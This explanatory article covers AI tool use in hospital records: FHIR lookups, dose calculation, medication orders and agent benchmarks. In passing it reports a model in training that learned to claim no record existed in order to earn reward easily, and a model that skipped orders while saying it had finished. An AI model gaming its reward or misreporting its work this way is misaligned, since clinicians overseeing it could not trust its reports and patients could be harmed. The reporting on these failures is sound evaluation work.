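# Tool Use by AI Models in Healthcare: What a Model May Read, Change and Block

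## How a model's output becomes an action

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can answer a question about a drug, but by itself it cannot open a patient's chart or order the drug. Tool use lets it do both. The software around the model supplies a list of operations, such as fetching a lab result or creating a prescription. The model writes a structured request for one of them, called a *tool call*, and other software carries out the request. The *host software* is the program that runs the model, receives its tool calls and decides whether to execute them. An *agent* is a model that chooses and makes a series of tool calls to finish a task.

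Jonathan Chen, a professor of medicine at Stanford, contrasted AI agents with chatbots in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025): "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things." He had in mind agents that fetch a patient's data, reason about it and enter orders for tests and drugs. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that most of the work used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or other controlled settings rather than patient care. They counted a system as an agent if it did any one of four things: run in loops, call tools, keep a memory between steps or coordinate several roles. A "healthcare agent" in the research literature may therefore have no access to patient records.

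### Records, standards and an example patient

Most of the important tools in a hospital connect to the electronic health record, or EHR. The US government's health IT office, in *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, describes the EHR as a digital version of the paper chart. It holds diagnoses, medications, allergies, lab results, clinicians' notes and billing details, and authorized staff at more than one organization can use it. Clinicians also use it to order blood tests, scans and drugs. A program with access to an EHR may be able to read the chart, place orders, or both.

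Nearly everything in the chart is protected health information (PHI). *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), uses that term for medical records and other health information that identifies a person. The rule falls under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and applies to health plans, the clearinghouses that process their data, and providers that conduct certain transactions electronically. A blood result with a patient's name on it is still PHI after a tool copies it into a model's conversation.

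Programs from different makers need a common way to request data from an EHR. HL7, an organization that writes health-data standards, publishes one called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into units called resources. A Patient resource identifies a person, and an Observation resource holds one measurement, such as a weight or a blood result. In MedAgentBench, the Stanford test behind Chen's remark, agents use FHIR to work in a virtual EHR.

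HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR to the United States, shows what an Observation contains. One sample records a blood result for a fictitious patient called Amy Shaw. Its code, 2160-0, means serum creatinine in LOINC, a public catalog of codes for tests and measurements. The status is final, the date is 5 July 2005 and the value is 1 mg/dL. Another sample, with the code 29463-7, gives her body weight as about 20 kg on 2 July 1999. A program that ignored the dates would pair what is presumably a small child's weight with a blood test from six years later, so a tool that returns a value without its date omits information the clinician needs.

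Health programs can use FHIR to exchange data. A model's host software can connect to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that is not specific to medicine. A hospital can put an MCP server, a program that offers tools, in front of its EHR. Any host that supports MCP can then list and call those tools. MCP is optional, since the large model companies have their own formats for tool calls, but the sequence of events is much the same in all of them.

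A fictitious 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg needs a treatment dose of enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant (a drug that hinders blood clotting). The dose depends on her weight and on how well her kidneys clear the drug. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, helps a clinician estimate her kidney function, and her serum level is 1.2 mg/dL. Too high a dose can make her bleed, and too low a dose may leave the clot untreated. Her doctor asks an assistant inside the EHR to help with the order, and the assistant first needs two numbers.

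### The tool-call cycle

The host first sends the model the doctor's request with a list of the available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a short description, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. Under MCP, the host gets the list from the server with a message called `tools/list`. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI then inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the user's words. The model reads the list as text and never receives the code behind a tool. If a description reads only "returns weight", the model cannot determine whether the tool returns this morning's weight or last year's.

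For the woman of 80, the model's next output might be this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_observation",
  "arguments": { "patient": "1042", "code": "29463-7" }
}
```

The tool name and patient number are fictitious; the code is the real one for body weight. At this point nothing has happened outside the model. The host has a piece of text in hand, and it can execute the request or refuse it. Suppose it executes. It passes the request to the hospital's MCP server in a message called `tools/call`, and the server turns it into a FHIR search. Elation, which makes EHR software, documents a search of this kind: a web request for Observations that specifies the patient and the code. Oracle's *Get a list of observations* sets out a similar search for Oracle's own records, with a note that the service still awaits production use in EHRs. Cut down to its essentials, the answer would look like this:

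```json
{
  "status": "final",
  "code": "29463-7",
  "date": "2026-10-05",
  "value": 50,
  "unit": "kg"
}
```

The host adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model writes a second call, `{"name": "get_observation", "arguments": {"patient": "1042", "code": "2160-0"}}`, and the host returns a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Many models can also write both calls at once. The cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary answer instead of a call or reaches a limit.

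Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which every new request repeats the earlier messages and adds the latest result. Each request therefore sends the patient's weight and creatinine to the model again. If an outside company runs the model, these data leave the hospital's systems each time.

Failures also go back to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, distinguishes protocol errors from execution errors. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which the model is unlikely to be able to fix. A date in the wrong format or a value out of range produces an execution error, which the host should pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This works well for a mistyped date but is riskier for a dose. If a server rejects a dose and returns the permitted range, the model can resubmit a dose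 within that range that is still wrong for the patient.

### What a model can touch

Anthropic says the model "never runs anything on its own", so what a model writes may not match what happens. If the model writes "I have ordered the enoxaparin" but makes no tool call, the EHR contains no order, even if the doctor believes it does. If it writes a well-formed call to an ordering tool that the server does not offer, it gets an error back. A model that somebody has tricked or that has made a mistake can still do only what the host software and the systems behind it allow.

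The first limit is the list of tools available to the model. OpenAI lets a developer restrict a model to a subset of its tools for a given request, and an MCP server may show callers only the tools their credentials permit. The second limit is the host's check of a call before running it. Bin Xu's survey of agent designs, *AI Agent Systems* (2026), treats this check as a standard part of the loop, in which the model proposes an action and the tool runs only after a separate component validates it. Finally, the server and the EHR can reject a request that the host has allowed.

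None of this happens by default everywhere. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policies, user consent and authorization decisions. Servers *must* validate inputs and control access. The specification also states that a person *should* always be able to deny a tool call, but "should" marks a recommendation in technical standards. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), has the same wording on confirmation prompts. A host can follow the message format exactly without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* describes a ready-made "tool runner" that executes tools automatically when the model calls them. This saves the developer from writing much routine code, but a hospital that wants a person or a rule to check each call has to make sure that such a check exists.

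The host can also check less when someone else runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the operation is usually complete before the developer's program receives any record of it. A hospital that turns on web search has in effect approved the searches in advance. If the model puts a patient's name into a query, the hospital's software receives the query after the search has run.

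A schema helps with a narrower problem, the format of the call. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's calls conform to the schema, so a required field is never missing and a number never arrives as a word. The content can still be wrong, since a call for patient 1024 fits the schema even if the doctor meant patient 1042. OpenAI advises shops and refund desks not to make the model fill in an argument that the program already knows, and the same advice applies to hospitals. If the doctor has a patient's chart open, the host can supply the patient number itself and leave that field out of the tool. The model then cannot select the wrong patient through that tool, because the tool has no field for a patient number.

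### Five steps of rising consequence

A *read tool* returns data without changing anything, while a *write tool* changes a record, places an order or sends a message. Both can handle the same kind of data. For example, HL7 lists both fetching a patient's lab results and recording or updating them as uses of its lab-result format.

An MCP server can label its tools accordingly. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes four labels, which state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a caller can safely repeat it, and whether it reaches external parties. Fetching a patient's weight twice does no harm, but if a network fault loses the reply to an anticoagulant order and the host sends the order again, the patient may end up with two orders. Hosts should assume the worst of a tool with no labels, and may skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool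 from a server they trust. However, the labels are only claims by whoever built the server, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

Two categories are too few for clinical work. Xu describes a range from read-only queries to irreversible operations, with more verification or human confirmation toward the irreversible end. A useful division for healthcare has five steps: looking up, calculating, drafting, committing, and operating a screen. They are ordered by how far an error can get before a person has a chance to stop it. This order does not strictly rank possible harm, since an incorrect patient weight that nobody questions can do more harm than a click that opens the wrong tab.

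When a model makes a mistake in a lookup, the record doesn't change, but a false number enters the conversation and each later step may build on it. The doctor can catch the error by comparing the number with the chart, which is easy if the assistant shows the patient, the value and the date, and tedious if it shows only a conclusion. A lookup on the wrong patient also discloses that patient's PHI, and correcting the error doesn't undo the disclosure. The people best placed to notice it are those who review the audit log, the stored record of who or what accessed or changed which data, but they see it only after the disclosure has happened.

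Calculating a dose also leaves the record unchanged. The model passes the patient's age, weight and creatinine to a calculator or works out the answer in its own text. A wrong dose looks just like a right one, so someone, such as the doctor or a pharmacist, has to check the inputs or repeat the arithmetic to catch an error. They can't do this quickly unless the inputs are shown next to the answer.

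A model drafts when it prepares an action for someone to review. An unsigned order for enoxaparin, a visit note and a reply to a patient's message are all drafts until somebody approves them. A drafting tool counts as a write tool if its drafts change a record. An unsigned order in the EHR does, and other staff may come across it there, but a suggestion in a chat window does not. If the dose is wrong, the doctor who signs the order is the person who could notice. She now checks a finished order instead of composing one, so her review protects the patient only to the extent that she reads the order carefully.

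A draft also needs an identifier, which adds another possible source of error. MCP keeps no session between calls, so Model Context Protocol suggests that a tool that creates something should return an identifier, which the model must copy into later calls. The server should check on every call that the caller has a right to the item. This check blocks callers without that right, but it doesn't catch a model that mixes up two drafts when the same doctor may sign either.

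Committing an action makes it take effect. Once the order is live, the pharmacy may prepare the drug and a nurse may inject it. The pharmacist, the nurse and the patient can still notice a wrong dose, but the order looks like any other unless the EHR marks it as a model's work. The hospital can cancel the order until the nurse gives the injection, which cannot be undone. Similarly, a clinic can send a correction to a message, but the patient may already have acted on the first version.

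A computer-use agent views a screen, clicks and types, as a member of staff would. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* treats an action such as taking a screenshot as a tool call like any other, which the host's code performs. A click is harder to check than a call to an ordering tool, which has separate fields for the patient, the drug and the dose that the host can test against rules. The click gives only a position on the screen, and from that alone the host cannot tell whether the button there closes a window or signs an order.

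A tool that lets a model operate the EHR through its screen can look up records, draft orders and submit them, with all the rights of the logged-in account. A screenshot captures everything on display, so a request for one patient's weight may also return a list of everyone on the ward. Someone watching the screen could see a wrong click as it happens. Otherwise, the first person to notice may be the pharmacist or nurse who receives the order, and the EHR's log may attribute the order to the account's owner.

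## Tools that read records and calculate

The assistant now has a weight of 50 kg and a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL for the woman of 80, and from these it can estimate how well her kidneys work. For drug dosing, clinicians often use creatinine clearance, roughly the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates it from age in years, weight in kilograms and serum creatinine in mg/dL:

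(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

For her, that is 60 × 50 / 86.4, or 34.7, and multiplying by 0.85 gives 29.5 mL/min. Patients below 30 mL/min need a lower total daily treatment dose of enoxaparin, and she is just under that threshold.

A calculator tool gets this sum right every time, but it works with whatever numbers the model passes to it.

| What the model passes to the calculator | Sum | Result (mL/min) |
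|---|---|---|
| The correct values | 60 × 50 / (72 × 1.2) × 0.85 | 29.5 |
| An outdated weight of 70 kg | 60 × 70 / (72 × 1.2) × 0.85 | 41.3 |
| A creatinine of 0.8 from another patient's chart | 60 × 50 / (72 × 0.8) × 0.85 | 44.3 |
| The wrong sex, so no factor of 0.85 | 60 × 50 / (72 × 1.2) | 34.7 |
| Creatinine in micromol/L, entered as 106 | 60 × 50 / (72 × 106) × 0.85 | 0.3 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Only one of the wrong results, 0.3, is implausible. It would mean that her kidneys had almost stopped working, and a tool can reject it with a simple range check. The other three are ordinary values for a woman of her age, and each would put her on the full dose.

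To catch those three errors, a tool needs information that the formula doesn't use, such as the date of the weight or the patient number attached to the creatinine. A tool that requires the date can reject a weight from last year, and one that requires a unit can automatically convert 106 micromol/L to 1.2 mg/dL. The model can also misread a correct result. If it rounds 29.5 to 30 before applying a rule for patients "below 30", she wrongly gets the full dose.

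Choosing the formula still leaves room for error, because clinicians may enter a patient's actual weight, an ideal weight for the patient's height, or an adjusted figure between the two. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of an 87-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, who weighs 48 kg and has an ideal weight of 59.6 kg. The paper's tool correctly used his actual weight and returned 25.2 mL/min. With his ideal weight, the same formula would give 31.3 mL/min.

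### Why the model hands the sum to a program

A model can also do the sum in its own text. It predicts digits the same way it predicts words, which doesn't guarantee that they are right. Short sums usually come out correct, but models are less reliable on slightly longer tasks, as Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* with a task that involves hardly any medicine.

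The researchers drew 50,000 visits at random from a year of emergency care at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They used these to make small tables in 25 sizes, from 5 rows by 5 columns to 25 by 25. Nine models had to count the rows that met one condition or, in a "filter" task, several conditions, including at least one exclusion. The researchers asked for the answer directly, and also had some of the models reason step by step first.

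| Model | Counting, direct | Counting, step by step | Filtering, direct | Filtering, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 77.6% | 49.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.0% | 72.3% | 35.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 42.4% | 21.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 63.3% | – | 60.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.0% | – | 28.9% | – |
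| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.4% | – | 20.3% | – |

The DeepSeek models reason before answering by default, so they had no separate step-by-step round. For the other four models, step-by-step reasoning helped a good deal, but less as the tables grew. GPT-4o scored about 95% on the smallest tables and under 60% on the largest.

In a third arm, the models wrote Python code for the filtering task, and the researchers' software ran it on the table. GPT-4o and the two Qwen models were nearly perfect, though this arm had only 50 runs per model, compared with 1,250 for each of the other settings. Some models also failed in a new way, by returning code in the wrong format. Llama-3.3-70B, the best model at filtering step by step, did this in 98% of runs, and the DeepSeek models did it in 34% to 50%. The models could not try again, whereas a host in real use would normally send the error back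 to the model.

These models are old, and current ones probably count better. Code has other advantages, though, because a program gives the same answer each time it runs on the same table, and a person can read the program to see what it counted.

A model that calculates with code can still misunderstand the question. In the Mount Sinai data, triage level 2 means "emergent" and covers 20% of the visits, while level 3 means "urgent" and covers 59%. If a model takes "urgent" to mean level 2, its program will accurately count the level 2 patients instead of the level 3 patients.

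### Finding the right entry

Klang and colleagues could put each whole table into the prompt, but a full chart is too big for that. According to *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), the raw FHIR data for a single patient can run to 800,000 lines. Designers therefore give the model read tools that return one part of the record at a time. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated EHR, gives the agent FHIR requests for reading the problem list, lab results, medication orders, notes and several other parts of the chart, and a different set of requests for creating orders. Narrow queries also keep unneeded names and addresses out of the conversation.

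The agent then has to know which part of the record to request. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,931 questions from clinicians about real, de-identified hospital records. The average record held about 9,000 FHIR resources, or about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Four out of five questions needed at most two of those resources.

OpenAI's o4-mini answered 50% of the questions correctly when it could search repeatedly and run code on what it found. Three other models scored between 44% and 47% with the same tools. Without code, o4-mini answered only 20% correctly, even though it retrieved slightly more of the relevant records. A program that always replied "nothing on record" would have scored higher, because about 24% of the questions have an empty answer.

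Several of the errors that Lee and colleagues describe produced that kind of reply. One agent had to count how many times a patient had had ostomy output (waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening) since a certain date. It searched the Procedure resources, found no match and answered 0, but the hospital had filed 68 measurements as Observations. Another agent looked for a breathing rate under its LOINC code, 9279-1, and reported that there was none for that day, but the hospital had recorded one under its own code, 220210. A third agent had to count prescriptions for famotidine, which reduces stomach acid. It looked for the drug's name inside each prescription, but the names were in separate Medication entries that the prescriptions pointed to, so it answered 0 instead of 1.

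None of these searches would necessarily have raised an error. A FHIR server returns an empty result whether the chart lacks the data or the agent searched the wrong part of it. For the woman who needs enoxaparin, a search for 29463-7 will come back empty if her hospital files weights under a local code, and the model may then look for a weight in an old note.

One remedy is to train a model on the way a particular server stores its data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rewarded it for each correct answer to a question from FHIR-AgentBench. Its score on 424 validation questions rose from 20% to 77%. The much larger GLM-5 scored 59% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 52%, but neither had practiced on that server, so the comparison favors the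 small model. During training, the model first learned to report that no record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward, and only later learned to find records. Most of its remaining failures involved links between resources, such as the one from a prescription to its drug. Knorr and colleagues call 77% "well below the bar for autonomous clinical use", and they did not test the model on another hospital's server.

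In *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), the better method also depended on how the question was phrased. Fetching records first and then reading them worked better for questions in clinicians' terms, while writing a precise query first worked better when the same questions were in patients' words. No standard model got more than 42% of answers right overall.

### Reading what the entry means

An agent can retrieve the right entry and still misread it. A FHIR MedicationRequest shows that someone ordered a drug, not that a nurse gave it. For a patient on an anticoagulant, that difference could decide whether the next dose is due. An agent could also misread an Observation with the status "entered-in-error" as a negative result.

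*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error at Oracle Health AI, part of a company that sells EHRs. The study used 225 synthetic patients, with several versions of each chart. A vaccination at a given visit had the status "completed" in one version, "not-done" in another and both in a third, while a fourth had no record of it. The agent had to decide whether the chart supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted with itself or held too little evidence. It also had to cite the records behind its answer.

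The main experiment tested a single hint in the prompt, that FHIR gives a completed visit the status "finished". An agent that searches for "completed" visits will not find any. With the hint, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna achieved full success (correct labels, exact citations and a complete search) in 51.3% of tasks, up from 40.7%. But on the charts with too little evidence, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

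There is a possible explanation in the logs. Without the hint, the agent found the relevant visit in only 661 of these 900 cases. When it didn't find the visit, it could report insufficient evidence and be right by luck, and a benchmark that counts only correct answers would give that answer full credit. With the hint, it found the visit every time but then often misjudged what the chart contained. Of the 226 answers that went from right to wrong, 170 came from cases in which the agent found the visit only with the hint.

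The effect of the hint varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 36% to 80% in a replication, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly changed in smaller, exploratory runs. In a separate test on edited charts from 74 real patients, Cuturrufo and colleagues gave fuller instructions that spelled out how each status should count, and both OpenAI models rose from about 63% to at least 97%. This is good evidence that a model can follow rules for reading a record when it has them all. It is weaker evidence of how a model would perform in a hospital where nobody has written the rules down, because the researchers' own rules also determined the correct answers.

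Incomplete rules can do harm. One note explained which statuses make a lab result usable but left out the requirement that the result have a value and the rules for cancelled and conflicting records. Of 32 cases that lacked the evidence, Luna declared the claim supported in 15 with this note and in 3 with an irrelevant note of the same length.

### Choosing a calculator and filling it in

Once the model has the data, it needs the right formula and the right value in each field. The standard test is MedCalc-Bench, which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 calculators. Each question includes a patient note, from which the model must calculate one value. Some calculators are equations, like Cockcroft-Gault, and others add up points for the criteria a patient meets. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) divides the work into medical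 knowledge, information extraction and exact computation. A calculator tool can do the computation and supply the formulas, which are part of the medical knowledge, but the model still has to extract the information.

Zhong and colleagues built a system of this kind. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each calculator on the web, wrote a Python program and corrected it after testing it on eight solved examples. A small model, Qwen3-8B with extra training, then read each note and filled in the fields. The system got 86.7% of the answers right, compared with 69.5% for the same small model trained to answer without a tool.

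Other methods produce nearly the same scores. In Anthropic's test, which Zhong and colleagues cite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% with a general code tool. GLM-4.7 reached 85.5% on part of the test set when its prompt contained the calculator's rules. A good share of the gain may therefore come from having the correct formula, however the model gets it, but the models and test sets differ too much to settle this. Scores from the original MedCalc-Bench are not comparable with any of these, because physician-supervised audits found wrong, ambiguous and incomputable answers in it. Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version.

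Their system still got 146 answers wrong. In 80 of these, the small model had filled in a field incorrectly. It got 97.5% of all fields right, but one wrong field can make the answer wrong. For example, a man in an emergency department was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but his note never stated that he had high cholesterol. The model left out that risk factor, so his HEART score, which estimates cardiac risk, came out as 4 instead of 5.

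In the other 66 cases, the inputs were right but the tool was faulty. The steroid converter searched each drug name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. For one patient, it converted 162.9 mg of hydrocortisone to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of the correct 6.03 mg. A model's own arithmetic error may not recur with the next patient, but this program would make the same mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone until somebody noticed.

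The risk grows with the number of tools. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to turn abstracts from PubMed, the index of medical research, into 2,164 risk calculators. They checked the 50 most cited and 50 others chosen at random. These 100 calculators passed 91.6% of 500 unit tests, which compared their output with calculations done by hand. They passed 84.0% of 100 harder tests, which used values close to the cut-offs. The woman's 29.5 is also close to a cut-off. The researchers could find no online version of 96% of the 50 random calculators, so a hospital could compare those only with the original study.

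AgentMD also chooses which calculator to use. On 350 multiple-choice questions, it answered 87.7% correctly, against 40.9% for GPT-4 reasoning without the tools. But it picked the intended calculator only 82.3% of the time, so it reached at least 19 of its correct answers with a different one. A multiple-choice test allows for that kind of luck because the right answer is always listed, which isn't the case in a dosing decision.

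Real notes were harder for AgentMD. Jin and colleagues ran 16 common calculators on 698 emergency notes from Yale, and physicians reviewed the five highest-risk patients for each calculator. The physicians judged about 81% of these patients eligible for the calculator used. Among those at least partly eligible, 52.3% of the calculations were fully correct and another 28.5% were partly correct. The abstract's description of this as accurate seems generous, since nearly half the calculations contained some error. The two weakest calculators, one of them the HEART score, did badly because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes. When a calculator accepts an assumed "normal", its score looks as reliable as any other. It would be safer for the tool to name the missing value and return no score.

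Newer tests are broader. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) includes more than 700 calculation tasks. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to clinical work by combining the lookup with the calculation. In its 118 tasks, the agent isn't told which calculator to use. To estimate the risk for a patient with chest pain, for example, the agent has to query a database, decide which scores apply and compute them, using tools it reaches through MCP.

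All 23 models tested had trouble, including Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best at the time. They failed to use calculators that the task required and handled repeated database queries poorly. They also often did arithmetic in their own text instead of using the code tool, which allows the errors the tool was meant to prevent. For a routine calculation such as creatinine clearance, a hospital can have the host software run the formula whenever a doctor opens an order for a drug whose dose depends on it, rather than leaving the model to choose how to calculate it. The software can show the doctor the weight, the creatinine and their dates beside the result.

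## Tools that write orders and prescriptions

The woman's creatinine clearance of 29.5 mL/min determines how much enoxaparin she should get. A standard treatment dose on the drug's US label is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours. For patients with a clearance below 30 mL/min, the label lowers this to 1 mg per kilogram once a day. She weighs 50 kg, so she needs 50 mg once daily, and the assistant can now write the order:

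```json
{
  "name": "create_medication_order",
  "arguments": {
    "patient": "1042",
    "drug_code": "ENOX-INJ",
    "dose": 50,
    "unit": "mg",
    "route": "subcutaneous",
    "times_per_day": 1,
    "status": "draft"
  }
}
```

The tool name, patient number and drug code are fictitious, but orders in real systems have much the same fields.

### The fields of an order

The host can fill in the patient number from the open chart, as it can for a lookup. The drug needs a code because one drug may have several names. Two common coding systems in the US are RxNorm, which catalogs drugs by ingredient, strength and form, and the National Drug Code, which also identifies the maker and the package. If the model picks a valid code for the wrong drug, the server has no basis for rejecting the order.

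Dose and unit only make sense together. Enoxaparin usually comes at 100 mg per mL, so an order for 50 mL instead of 50 mg would be for 5,000 mg, and a simple range check would stop it. The route is harder to check. This patient should get the drug under the skin, but doctors also inject it into a vein for some heart attacks, so a server can't reject every intravenous order. Changing the frequency from once to twice a day doubles the daily amount, but the order still looks normal.

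The last field is the order's status, which in FHIR is `draft` for a draft and `active` for a live order. A model that is allowed to choose the status can therefore make an order live by changing one word. The host can prevent this by setting the status itself.

With the outdated weight of 70 kg, which gives a clearance of 41.3 mL/min, the assistant would have ordered the standard dose for that weight, 70 mg twice daily. That is 140 mg a day instead of 50 mg, or 2.8 times the right amount. The old weight makes each injection 1.4 times the right size and, by raising her calculated clearance above the threshold, doubles the number of injections.

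Every field in this order is valid, and the order would be right for many adults who weigh 70 kg. Some hospitals have software that compares the dose with the patient's weight, but if it reads the same 70 kg from the chart, it won't flag the dose. To catch the error, somebody has to weigh her again or notice the date of the old weight.

### From the order to the injection

When the host allows the call, the server first checks that the required fields are present, the drug code exists and the dose is a number. The EHR may then check for allergies, interactions and excessive doses. A draft waits for the doctor's signature, while a live order goes to the pharmacy.

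In a typical hospital, a pharmacist reviews the order and releases the drug. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the syringe, gives the injection and records it. The scan can catch a syringe meant for another patient or a drug that doesn't match the order, but not a mistake in the order itself. If the order is for 70 mg, a 70 mg syringe will pass the scan. The pharmacist is more likely to notice the mistake, but if she calculates the clearance from the weight in the chart, she will also get 41.3.

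### Repeated and cancelled orders

An order that is correct in every field can also cause harm if it is placed twice. If the reply to the order for 50 mg once daily is lost and the host resends the order, the two orders total 100 mg a day. That is the full dose for a woman of her weight with healthy kidneys, so the duplicate cancels the reduction her kidneys require.

The standard way to prevent duplicate orders is for the host to give each intended order a unique identifier and send it with every retry. If the server recognizes the identifier, it returns the existing order instead of creating another. FHIR also has an optional "conditional create", which makes a new record only if no matching one exists.

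Identifiers don't help if the doctor asks again an hour later, because the assistant writes a new order with a new identifier. The assistant has to search for active orders first, and that search can miss one. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues asked an improved agent for the Stanford benchmark to stop a patient's drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The agent cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed another that had no drug code and named ondansetron only in free text.

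A hospital can't simply block every second anticoagulant either. Doctors often give enoxaparin and warfarin together for several days, until the warfarin takes effect.

Cancelling an order is also a write, and it can fail. In another task, the agent had to find duplicate heparin orders and stop the older one. It had a tool for creating medication orders but none for cancelling them, and it didn't work out that it was supposed to create a medication order with the status "cancelled". Even that might not have worked on an ordinary FHIR server, because creating a second record leaves the first one active. A program has to update the original record, so a hospital that wants a model to stop orders should give it a separate tool for doing that.

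A successful cancellation stops only future doses. Once the nurse has injected 70 mg of enoxaparin, the woman's weak kidneys clear it slowly, and the antidote, protamine, only partly reverses its effect. Catching the error early still helps a good deal, because the first injection gives her 20 mg too much, and the second, 12 hours later, adds another 70 mg that she should not have had. If the assistant reports "order cancelled", it may be right about the EHR, but the doctor also has to find out whether the nurse has already given a dose.

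### How well models write orders

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested orders like these in a virtual EHR with about 785,000 entries from the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories. Half of the tasks only require the agent to find information, while the rest can require it to change the record, for example by documenting a blood pressure or ordering a test, a referral or a drug.

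In one of the drug tasks, the agent looks up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, orders a replacement. The instructions call for 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 mmol/L below 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 should get 30 mEq. The agent has nine functions and at most eight rounds. It gets only one attempt because one wrong action can harm a patient. The researchers compared the agent's answers on read tasks with reference answers, and on write tasks they checked the order's content against rules.

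The first scores, from early 2025, are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the best overall score, 69.67%, with 85.33% on the read tasks and 54.00% on the write tasks. GPT-4o scored 72% on the read tasks and 56% on the write tasks. Nine of the 12 models did better on the read tasks. The other three did better on the write tasks, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 71.33% on those and 52.67% on the read tasks.

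Formatting errors account for some of these differences. A model failed a read task if it answered in a sentence when the test required only a number, and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often by wrapping its call in extra formatting. Longer tasks were also much harder. Claude completed every one-step task but only 23% of those that took three or more steps.

Better tools soon raised the scores. In the original test, the model had to write out each web request itself. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 structured tools, a calculator and fuller instructions, and it completed 91% of the same 300 tasks. They then had a model write a short correction for some of the tasks it had failed and added these corrections to the agent's instructions, which raised the score to 98%. The corrections came from tasks of the same ten types, so the 98% measures performance on familiar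 work. The agent completed 88.67% of 300 new tasks. Chen and colleagues put the standard for clinical use above 95%.

One of the agent's errors came from an ambiguous instruction to replace potassium if the level was low and to "pair this order" with a blood test the next morning. The agent unnecessarily ordered the blood test for patients with normal potassium, and Chen and colleagues report that in earlier attempts it ordered potassium for them too. Too much potassium can stop the heart. The researchers concede that a person might also misunderstand "pair this order", though probably not so badly as to give potassium to somebody who doesn't need it.

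### Orders that never reach the record

The original benchmark doesn't carry out the agent's orders. The virtual EHR takes about 90 seconds to start, and Jiang and colleagues didn't want to reset it after every task. Their software therefore checks only that an order is readable as data and then returns a success message to the agent.

To see what this hides, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, sent the same order to the benchmark's own server at two addresses that agents had used. The server created the order at the first address and rejected it at the second. The benchmark would have sent the agent a success message both times. In a hospital, an agent with such a faulty connection would tell the doctor that it had placed an order that didn't exist.

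They also repeated 50 of the tasks five times each with identical inputs. The models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, small open models that a hospital could run on its own computers. With a common setting that adds some randomness to the output, Llama wrote at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not others. In 28, it changed something clinically important, such as the test, the recorded value, the drug or the dose, although the drug changed in only five tasks and the dose in three.

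The benchmark's score often did not reflect these differences between runs. In 22 of the 43 tasks, every run got the same verdict, nearly always a fail, although the agent had done something different each time. When Llama left out an order in the 26 mixed tasks, it usually said it had finished, so nothing in its output would have alerted a doctor. Placing no order was correct in some of these tasks, but the researchers did not separate those cases.

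These results do not carry over to the best models, because both models tested were weak at the tasks, with average pass rates between 18% and 31%. Neither model passed a task in all five runs while changing what it ordered, so the results do not show whether stronger models would vary their orders on tasks they pass consistently.

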